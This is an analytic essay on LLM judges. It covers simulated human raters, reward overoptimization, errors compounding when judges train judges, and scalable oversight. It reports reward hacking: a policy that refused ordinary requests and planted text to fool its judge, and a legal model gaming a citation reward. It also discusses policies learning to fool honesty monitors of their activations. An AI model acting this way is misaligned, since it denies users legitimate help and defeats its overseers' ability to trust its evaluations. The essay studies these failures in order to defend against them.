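*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines when researchers can draw conclusions about people from simulations. Researchers often show that simulated and human answers look alike in one setting, then use the simulation alone in a related one. Hullman and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for exploration, such as finding a confusing question before a survey goes out, but not for confirming a claim about people.

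They describe two conditions under which simulated answers could simply replace human ones. One is that the model hasn't trained on the test questions or on similar ones it will face later. Otherwise, it may do well by recalling published results. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this. Their twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stick with the preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a new one.

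The other condition is that the simulator's errors don't distort the quantity researchers want to know. Suppose doctors and nurses both give an answer 50 points on average, but a simulator predicts an average of 55 for doctors and 45 for nurses. Its average error is zero, yet its predictions show a 10-point disagreement that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers who could rule out such errors would no longer need the simulation.

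They prefer to collect some human answers and use them to correct the simulated ones, as with the estimates for LLM judges. The corrected estimates remain valid even when the simulator is poor, but the benefit is then small. In one study they cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

Some researchers want to use simulations where people can't answer, for example to study past attitudes or to complete questionnaires too long and complex for most people. There are no human answers to correct the simulation in these cases, so its use depends entirely on how closely it matches people in other settings.

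### Simulating an opinion nobody has

A nurse who looks at a printout of an activation has no opinion about whether it shows an honest plan, so a faithful simulation of her would say "I don't know". If a simulator gives a definite verdict, it must be predicting something else, such as what she would say about an English translation of the activation, or what she would conclude after years of study with expert help. These could lead to different verdicts, so developers have to choose which one the simulator should predict before they can judge how faithful it is.

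They can then measure fidelity only on readable stand-ins. For a distant kind of case, the evidence on new topics is a warning. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, built a benchmark from the papers of 217 AI researchers. Models had to work out how a researcher would approach a problem in a field that was new to them. An LLM judge scored the similarity to the researcher's actual reasoning from 1 to 5:

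| Material given to the model | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 3.41 |
| Another researcher's past work | 2.94 | 3.19 |
| The researcher's own work on earlier topics | 3.13 | 3.33 |
| The researcher's other work on the new topic | 3.44 | 3.59 |

Giving the model the researcher's earlier work produced better results than giving it a stranger's, so something personal carried over. But it was no better than giving the model nothing, and only work on the same topic clearly helped. For a state no one can inspect, same-topic work doesn't exist, because the person has never judged such a state.

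A closer stand-in would use activations that correspond to text people can read. Developers could collect nurses' ratings of a chatbot's written answers, then have a simulator predict those ratings from the chatbot's activations alone. They could train it on some topics and test it on others to see how quickly its accuracy falls as the topics become less similar. A good result would show that the simulator can predict a nurse's rating from activations when they correspond to something she could have read. It wouldn't show whether the simulator can predict how she would rate a plan that never appears in the text.

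Matching each rater accurately may not matter much for the most serious cases. If 98 of 100 nurses would object to a plan to falsify a patient's chart, a simulator that predicts an objection from every nurse is right about 98 of them, even if it has no information about how they differ. It could still fail to detect the plan in the activation, and comparing its predictions with nurses' judgments of written cases wouldn't reveal that.

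## What happens when a system is trained to please the judge?

Most tests of a judge use items that weren't chosen for their high scores. But training favors items that score well, and an item can score well either because it is good or because the judge overrates it. A judge can therefore be accurate on average and still be a poor guide to the items that training favors.

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n answers to a question, the judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Suppose 99% of a chatbot's answers are ordinary, with true scores spread evenly between 0 and 9, and the judge scores these correctly. The other 1% are confident nonsense with a true score of 0, and the judge gives them 10.

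| Answers sampled | Chance that the judge picks nonsense | Average judge's score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 9.6 | 3.3 |
| 300 | 95% | 9.9 | 0.4 |

With ten samples, this judge is very useful. With 300, the samples almost always include some nonsense, and the judge picks it every time. The judge's average score rises with the number of samples, so a developer who saw only that score would think more sampling kept helping. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

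### Which errors do harm

A judge's errors affect selection only if they change which item scores highest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same amount to every score, which doesn't change the answer it picks.

Random errors make selection less effective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a judge whose score is the true quality plus unrelated noise. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, then on average

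true gain = judge's gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality has a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1, an answer that the judge puts 4 points above average is really about 3 points above it. The user gets less than the judge's score suggests, but picking higher scores still leads to better answers.

Selection does harm when the judge's error depends on something that training can increase. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the reward model's training data, so it learns to favor length. Training the policy then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra words no longer help. The reward model's error was small on ordinary answers but becomes large on these longer ones. Gao and colleagues think this kind of distribution shift was the main reason true scores eventually fell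 in their experiments.

### How far can optimization go?

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this fall, but collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" judge, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. Then they optimized a policy for a smaller model's score and tracked the gold judge's score as well.

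They measured how much the policy had changed with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(y) × log [π(y) / π₀(y)], summed over all answers y,

where π₀(y) is the starting policy's probability of giving answer y and π(y) is the new policy's. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. If an answer had a probability of 1% and the policy now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n.

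Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fit the gold judge's scores well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, α is how fast the true score would rise if the judge held up, and β is how quickly its errors eat into that gain. For illustration, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives:

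| Answers sampled | Distance d | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0.00 |

With the same values, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at a distance of about 20 and returns to zero at about 55. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because the two methods actually have different values of α and β, and reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal scores from the smaller judge, the results looked much more alike.

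The researchers also chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges and more training data led to better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of any size did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too.

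The experiment's main weakness is that the gold judge was also a model. If it shared a flaw with the smaller judges, exploiting that flaw counted as real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want, so the decline in real quality could start earlier than it does in their curves.

### More labels, and other shapes of curve

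Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the achievable gain depends on the amount of training data. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence allowed, they found that the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

K limits how hard the policy can search for good answers, and M limits how well the judge can recognize them. The tighter limit determines the gain. Increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6 and would increase the maximum gain by only about 40%. Doubling the maximum gain available from 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons. The formula also suggests that developers should increase K only in step with log M, because going further risks exploiting the judge's errors.

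Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with M using a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 99% of the variation for the smallest judge, but so did a formula using log M without the square root. The evidence for steeply diminishing returns is therefore strong, but the exact curve is less certain. Again, no people supplied labels, and the researchers selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

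Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true score changes direction at most once as best-of-n selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout, depending on how true quality varies across the judge's ranking. If it falls throughout, the original policy is the best one.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges choose among answers to medical and scientific questions, and a stronger language model graded the winners. Encouragingly, the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four answers to 17.2 with 40, with no sign of a decline. But 40 answers correspond to a distance of only about 1.6, so a decline could still appear with more answers.

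### Good at judging, bad for training

Developers might hope to avoid overoptimization by training on whichever judge agrees best with people. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that agreement can be a poor guide to how a judge will perform in training. They used a large language model as the gold judge, trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. Some of the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. Agreement here is on a scale where 100 is perfect:

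| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's final score for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning, not taught by example | 85.1 | Low |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |

The two smaller judges had almost the same agreement, but only one led to a policy that the gold judge rated highly. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

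When the researchers read the successful policy's answers, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge into approving the refusals. This is reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the trick didn't stop it. The policy also fooled a different judge on a public benchmark, which chose its creative writing over a baseline model's about 90% of the time. The gold judge was supposed to reveal when the smaller judges failed, but it shared the weakness that the policy had learned to exploit.

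A judge can also be accurate but provide too little information for training. A common form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to the same question and learns only from the differences between their scores. If the judge correctly passes every answer, the policy learns nothing from them, even if some are much better than others. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge that gives every answer the same score adds no ranking information in this kind of training.

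Zhang and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect. They had judges either mark each item in a rubric as true or false, or rate it from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two judges, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false marks in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Many of the improvements were small. Ratings led to fewer ties, which probably explains much of their advantage.

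The judge's accuracy still matters. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared four sources of reward for training an agent to operate a phone. With a rule-based checker that was 94.6% accurate, the agent's best success rate on easy tasks was 54.6%. With two LLM judges, each 88.8% accurate, the agent reached 42.6% and 39.9%. Four rewards are too few to establish a general rule. Phone tasks also usually have a clear outcome, so persuasive nonsense is less likely to fool a judge there than in an essay.

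### When the check fails too

Sometimes training also ruins the measure that developers use to look for reward hacking. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a bad reward based on the number of citations, legal terms and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a final "yes" or "no" in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

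The researchers designed a separate score to detect answers that merely looked lawyerly. During training, its average rose from 0.84 to 0.98, out of a maximum of 1. Almost every answer then had the same high score, so the score could no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It failed because it depended mostly on length, which the reward also favored. A second check tested whether citations had a plausible format, and all 12 case names that the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers passed. Only looking them up in a legal database could show whether the cases were real.

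This experiment used a simple hand-written formula rather than a learned judge, and the researchers ran it only once. The collapse may also be partly an accident of the setup. Responses were limited to 256 tokens and the answer had to come last, so a long response could run out of space before the answer. But the length reward encouraged the model to write long responses, and the check failed regardless of why the answers disappeared.

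### Remedies that work while people can judge

The usual defense is to keep the policy close to where it started. Developers subtract a penalty from the judge's score, so that training maximizes

judge's score − λ × KL,

where a larger λ keeps the policy closer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping training early. It can prevent the worst of the decline, but it didn't raise the best true score the policy could reach, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that a penalty didn't prevent reward hacking in their experiments.

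Wahi points out that distance alone doesn't determine harm. In the example at the start, always giving nonsense requires a KL divergence of only about 4.6, because 1% of the original answers were already nonsense. If the policy also used a valuable skill in one answer in 1,000, always using that skill would require about 6.9. A limit of 5 would let the policy give nonsense every time but prevent it from using the skill every time.

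To decide where to set the limit, developers can use HedgeTune, a method by Khalaf and colleagues that calculates the point where the true score peaks. In a simulation where the judge was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, adjusting the strength of selection raised the average true score by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples. But HedgeTune needs a set of examples with true scores.

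Another option is to train several judges and use their average or lowest score. Suppose each of three judges has a 10% chance of overrating a kind of bad answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three will overrate it only 0.1% of the time, so using the lowest score will usually catch it. But if all three learned from raters who were fooled by that kind of answer, the lowest score may be as wrong as the others. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

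Fresh human labels are the strongest remedy because they correct the judge on the answers the policy now gives. In the example at the start, a person who read ten random answers from the original policy would have about a 10% chance of seeing any nonsense. If they read ten answers the judge had picked from samples of 100, they would almost certainly see some. Selection concentrates the judge's mistakes, which makes them easier to find. Developers can then add the new labels to the training data and retrain the judge.

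Gao and colleagues estimated how much this would help. If developers retrain the judge at k evenly spaced points along the way, the reinforcement learning formula becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1 and β = 0.25, moving a distance of 4 with one judge gives a gain of 2.6, while covering the same distance in four rounds with fresh labels gives 4.0. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances add up. The formula is not valid for very short rounds. Ye and Benton's experiments provide some support, since updating the judge with expert feedback during training greatly improved their results, although their expert was a language model.

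Retraining can also fail. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a judge and a policy keep adapting to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. New labels help only if they contain information the judge didn't already have.

Developers can also run tests that play no part in training. Wahi describes a defect-finding system that was given revised written instructions. The revision raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but it had made the system copy the judge's preferred vocabulary. A separate measure of whether the system identified defects correctly hadn't improved, which exposed the problem. Such a test has to use different evidence than the judge does, as the legal experiment showed. It also loses its independence if developers keep choosing whichever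 version of the policy passes it.

Developers may be able to catch some problems by screening judges before training. To that end, *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) examines which published weaknesses of LLM judges a policy exploits when trained on a particular judge. Screening helps with known weaknesses, but the policy may exploit others.

### No fresh labels for unreadable states

Suppose developers train a policy to have activations that a judge labels "honest". Training changes the activations, and the judge may overrate some of the new ones. Nobody can correct the judge, because no person can tell which of the new activations are honest. In the table at the start of this section, the developers would see the judge's scores but not the true scores. If the judge's average score rises from 4.6 to 9.9, they can't tell whether the policy has become more honest or has learned to produce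 activations that the judge overrates.

This also weakens the other remedies. Without true scores, HedgeTune can't find where to stop. Several judges may agree because they learned from the same readable cases. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that, in training generally, correlated errors and reward hacking become a bigger risk as feedback depends less on independent evidence.

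People could label translations of the new activations, but their labels wouldn't correct the translator's mistakes. Training could then favor activations that translate into reassuring explanations, whatever the activations represent. People could also label parts of a very long record, but they might miss harm spread across it.

The closest substitute for fresh labels is probably to plant new flaws as training goes on. Developers could take a copy of each version of the policy, train a known deception into it, and test whether the judge still detects it. A failure would show that the judge no longer works on the changed activations. A success would be weaker evidence, because the developers chose the planted deception, while training favors whatever deceptions the judge misses.

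## How do errors build up when judges train other judges?

Developers can use a judge's labels to train another judge as well as a policy. They do this when human labels are slow or expensive to collect, or when nobody can supply them. The new judge may then label data for a third, and so on, so only the first judge learns directly from people's verdicts.

Suppose people grade 10,000 short mathematical proofs, and a developer trains a judge on the grades. The judge then wrongly passes a new proof that uses the word "clearly" in place of a missing step, and the developer adds this label to the training data for a second judge. If the mistake was a one-off, correct labels on similar proofs will outweigh it, and the second judge will probably grade such proofs correctly. But if the first judge passes every proof that uses "clearly" in this way, the training data will contain many consistent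 examples of the mistake, and the second judge will learn to pass such proofs too.

### Ten steps at 97%

The simplest model of this loop assumes that each step keeps 97% of the correct labels correct, that errors at different steps are independent, and that no step corrects a wrong label. After n steps, the share of correct labels is 0.97ⁿ, which is 91% after three steps, 74% after ten, and just under half after 23. Each judge would still agree with the one before it at least 97% of the time, so a developer who compared only neighboring judges would not notice the decline.

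In practice, later steps may correct some errors. If each step also fixes 30% of the wrong labels it inherits, the share of correct labels falls to about 91% and stays there, because at that point each step fixes as many labels as it spoils.

Later steps can also magnify an error. Suppose 1% of proofs use the word "clearly" to cover a gap, and the judge passes all of them but is wrong about only 2% of the others. It is right about 97% of proofs overall. A policy trained on the judge's scores then learns to cover gaps this way, and eventually does so in 20% of its proofs. The judge is now right about only 78% of the policy's proofs, and a fifth of the labels it produces for its successor mark a proof with a gap as correct.

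### Judges that make the same mistakes

Having several judges vote on each label catches fewer errors when the judges tend to err on the same items. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). If they always err on the same items, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time.

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This is probably partly because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different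 companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reports the same trend across 130 models. It also finds that nine LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test with an answer key (51% versus 41%). If developers used such judges to choose the next judge, this bias would tend to preserve the mistakes the judges share.

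A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel of n judges is worth:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges like them could never raise this above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. However, the "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Some of the shared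 errors may therefore be reasonable minority readings.

Newer models are more accurate but still share many of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. The three judges were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

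A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so in most cases where the vote was wrong, some model had the right answer. A developer could use only the best model, but would need trusted labels to know which one that is.

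### A proof grader that took over from its teachers

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a real system in which automated labels replaced human ones. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model to write and grade proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Mathematical experts first scored a set of model-written proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A grader, called the verifier, then learned to write a critique of a proof followed by a score. If it used the required format, its reward was 1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

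Under this reward, the verifier could invent a mistake in a flawed proof and still earn full reward by giving the right score. The experts therefore also graded some of the critiques, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality score of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's accuracy in scoring proofs stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied those quality scores, and the verifier had been rewarded for raising them, so they are weak evidence that invented mistakes became rarer.

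The researchers used the verifier's scores to train a model to write proofs. As this model improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts took longer to find them. At first the researchers helped the experts by showing them several of the verifier's critiques. They then automated the labeling:

1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier gives m opinions on each critique that reports a problem, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
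3. If at least k confirmed critiques give the proof the lowest score that any critique gave it, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported problem survives, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to an expert.

This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The paper describes how the labels were checked in only one sentence, which states that quality checks confirmed that they "aligned well with expert judgments". The paper doesn't give the number of labels checked, the rate of agreement, the kinds of error found, or the values of n, m and k.

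The procedure should work well for flaws that the verifier misses only some of the time. If each critique has an independent 5% chance of detecting a flaw, 64 critiques have a 96% chance of detecting it at least once. But if the verifier never detects flaws of that kind, extra critiques don't help, and the proof gets a score of 1, meaning correct. The meta-verifier can't catch the omission, because it only reviews problems that the verifier reports. Proofs with these flaws therefore enter the next round's training data labeled as correct. The researchers also trained the verifier to do the meta-verifier's job and used it as the starting point for the proof writer, so all three roles may miss the same flaws.

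The best evidence that errors stayed under control comes from human experts who graded the finished system's work. They found that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and they gave it 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Two rounds of automated labels evidently didn't ruin the system, but the results don't show what ten rounds would do. They also don't show what would happen with work people can't check, because the experts could read every proof they graded.

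### Models that reward themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single model both to write answers and to judge them. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that matched human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers trained it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the improved model.

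This judge got better at each step, although the simple model predicts that it should get worse. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, with no new human labels. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that follows instructions better also grades better, because grading is a form of instruction following. But they trained only three versions of the model, and expected the improvement to level off. Average answer length more than doubled, from 1,092 to 2,552, so some of the apparent improvement in the answers may come from a preference for length.

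In later experiments, performance soon declined. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a version of Llama 3 8B trained on an LLM judge's verdicts won 20.3% of comparisons with a reference model after one round of training, 21.8% after two and 16.9% after three.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve a model's judging by having it compare pairs of its own judgments and learn from the ones it preferred. Over four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. But the comparisons also magnified a bias toward high scores. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, the model preferred the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The judge's average score for the original model's answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, although that model hadn't changed.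 The judge's agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain didn't last.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a much larger gap between a judge's verdicts and the truth. Zhou trained Qwen3-4B on its own verdicts about its answers to grade-school math problems, and kept its accuracy low by preventing it from writing out its reasoning. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of judges from three model families, which passed an answer only if all three agreed, still passed 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time before this training, so it produced fewer wrong answers for the judge to reward. The gap after training was only about 9 percentage points.

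*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoids training the judge on its own verdicts. A "Challenger" model writes difficult tasks and a "Solver" model answers them. The judge learns from pairs of answers, which the researchers rank by how the answers were made. They assume that the Solver's answer is better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer well, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one the Solver writes in a single attempt. Performance kept improving for at least ten rounds, while that of two earlier methods declined after two rounds.

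These assumptions will be wrong for some pairs. But a mistake in the previous judge doesn't directly become a label for the next one, so errors don't compound as they do in the 97% model. The judge could still learn a systematic bias, such as preferring longer answers if answers assembled from subtasks are usually longer.

### Does amplification lose reliability at each step?

Researchers disagree about whether errors compound in amplification, where an overseer delegates questions to copies of an AI system and a new system learns to give the combined answers. Critics argue that each round of learning adds mistakes, so reliability should fall exponentially with the number of rounds. Others reply that the overseer can also use the copies to remove mistakes.

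Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time. In each round, the overseer takes a majority vote of three copies, and a new system trained on those votes gets 3% of the correct answers wrong. If the copies' errors are independent, the error rate falls to 5.7% after one round and settles at about 3.3%. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting removes none of them, and only 66% of answers are right after ten rounds. Splitting a question into easier parts may remove more errors than voting does, but it won't fix a misconception that affects every part. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many mistakes the copies share.

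*Problems with Amplification/Distillation* also objects that the process may have no stable target to return to. Each round must pass an imperfect local test of whether the system is still aligned, and the essay compares the result to a random walk. It adds that selection could make the drift worse. If the overseer always stops at the first plan they like, later systems learn to produce plans that overseers like quickly, and after a few rounds they may be very good at manipulation. A commenter replies that Christiano wants each system to try to help the user and keep the user in control. Such a system might correct its own errors and work despite more of them than one that has to learn human values exactly, though the commenter says this advantage "may well be a mirage".

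Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on a similar process in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. In their model, a trusted AI system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a stronger one still. They estimated how performance in four oversight games depends on general capability, measured with Elo ratings like those in chess. For a total gap of 400 points, at which a chess player would be expected to score about 91% against the weaker opponent, they estimated these chances of successful oversight:

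| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances were even lower for larger gaps. These figures are extrapolated from simple games, not measured in an actual chain of overseers, so the differences between games are probably more informative than the exact percentages.

### What would stop the growth?

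Shortening the chain helps only if the remaining steps don't become too hard. Suppose one large step from a weak overseer to a strong system succeeds 60% of the time. Two smaller steps that each succeed 85% of the time would have a 72% overall chance of success, but four steps at 90% each would have only a 66% chance. Engels and colleagues therefore looked for the number of steps with the best overall chance of success.

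Checking each judge against people is more direct. The comparison has to use human labels that were not used in training, because in the 97% model every judge agrees well with its predecessor. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that the effective meaning of a written rubric can change during training even if its wording stays the same. It suggests comparing scores with a fixed judge or with held-out human labels, though a fixed judge would keep its original blind spots. Tests outside the training loop can also reveal problems that the loop's own scores miss. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), a model's pass rate in training peaked at about 70% while its score on a separate coding test was falling.

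If a check finds a problem, developers still need correct labels to fix it. Under the simple model, starting again from fresh human labels every three steps would keep the share of correct labels above 91%. People might be able to focus on cases where judges disagree or where the policy has changed most, but they should also label a random sample, because judges with the same blind spot won't disagree.

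More varied judges can help too. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading ones increased its value from 1.9 effective votes to 3.8. On one dataset, this raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On a second dataset about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose how to combine the votes.

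Changing how a judge works may reduce errors more than adding judges does. Zhou required the judge to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading. The share of wrong answers it passed fell from 72% to about 1%, and when Zhou used this method as the training reward, the judge did not start passing wrong answers. The method requires a judge that can usually solve the problem itself, which is true for grade-school math but may not be for harder questions.

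For activations, people can supply these checks and labels only on cases they can read, so they could miss a judge that had drifted only in how it scores activations. The approach in *J-Zero* may transfer better, because it needs only pairs that developers can rank from how they made them. Developers could train one copy of a model to deceive, leave another copy alone, and teach each new judge to tell their activations apart. Those labels wouldn't come from the previous judge, so its errors couldn't build up in them. But planted flaws may look different from natural ones, and every judge in the chain would share that weakness.

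## Is a learned judge's approval still human approval?

When a judge labels an activation "acceptable", its developer may want to say that people approve of the activation, even though no person could have assessed it. That claim relies on a chain to human approval, the steps by which a label is supposed to get its authority from real people. Someone who calls the chain intact may mean that the judge learned from human verdicts, that its verdict matches what people would say if they could understand the activation, or that real people knowingly adopted the judge and can withdraw it. Each of these can be true when the other two are false.

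In a hypothetical hospital, an AI system plans patients' care and a learned judge scores the system's activations. The developer trained the judge on nurses' ratings of 50,000 written plans, which they had made for another project. The judge learned to favor confident plans, so it approves an activation representing a plan to delay treatment for patients who seldom complain. The nurses would object if they understood the activation, and nobody told them or the hospital about the judge. Its approval is human only in the sense that it learned from human verdicts.

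Suppose the developer trains a judge on records of which plans harmed patients, with no human ratings, and again tells nobody. By luck or good design, the judge gives the verdicts the nurses would give if they could understand the activations. The nurses would agree with this judge, but they had no part in making or choosing it.

Finally, suppose the hospital's board reads an honest description of a judge trained on cost data, votes to use it for a year, and keeps the right to switch it off. The judge then approves many plans that the nurses would reject. The board still authorized its use, even though the judge learned nothing from human verdicts.

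A developer can check what data a judge was trained on and who agreed to use it. It is much harder to establish whether the judge's verdicts on activations match what people would say, and people disagree about whether a match would be enough to count as human approval.

### What Hugh would say with time and help

Christiano's approval-directed agent targets the rating Hugh would give after reflection, which may differ from the one he would give at a glance. On Arbital, Christiano suggests asking a question-answering system to predict how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. This hypothetical Hugh can also have powerful computers, many assistants and the benefit of hindsight. If there is a fact about what he would say, a model can try to estimate it, and the estimate may reflect Hugh's values better than a hasty rating by the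 real Hugh.

The answer depends on how Hugh rates actions and what he is supposed to know. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for staying, so he crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a fatal one, and 0.995 to staying, Arthur stays, because the expected rating for crossing is still only 0.99. So "what Hugh would approve of" doesn't determine which action Arthur should take until someone specifies how Hugh gives ratings.

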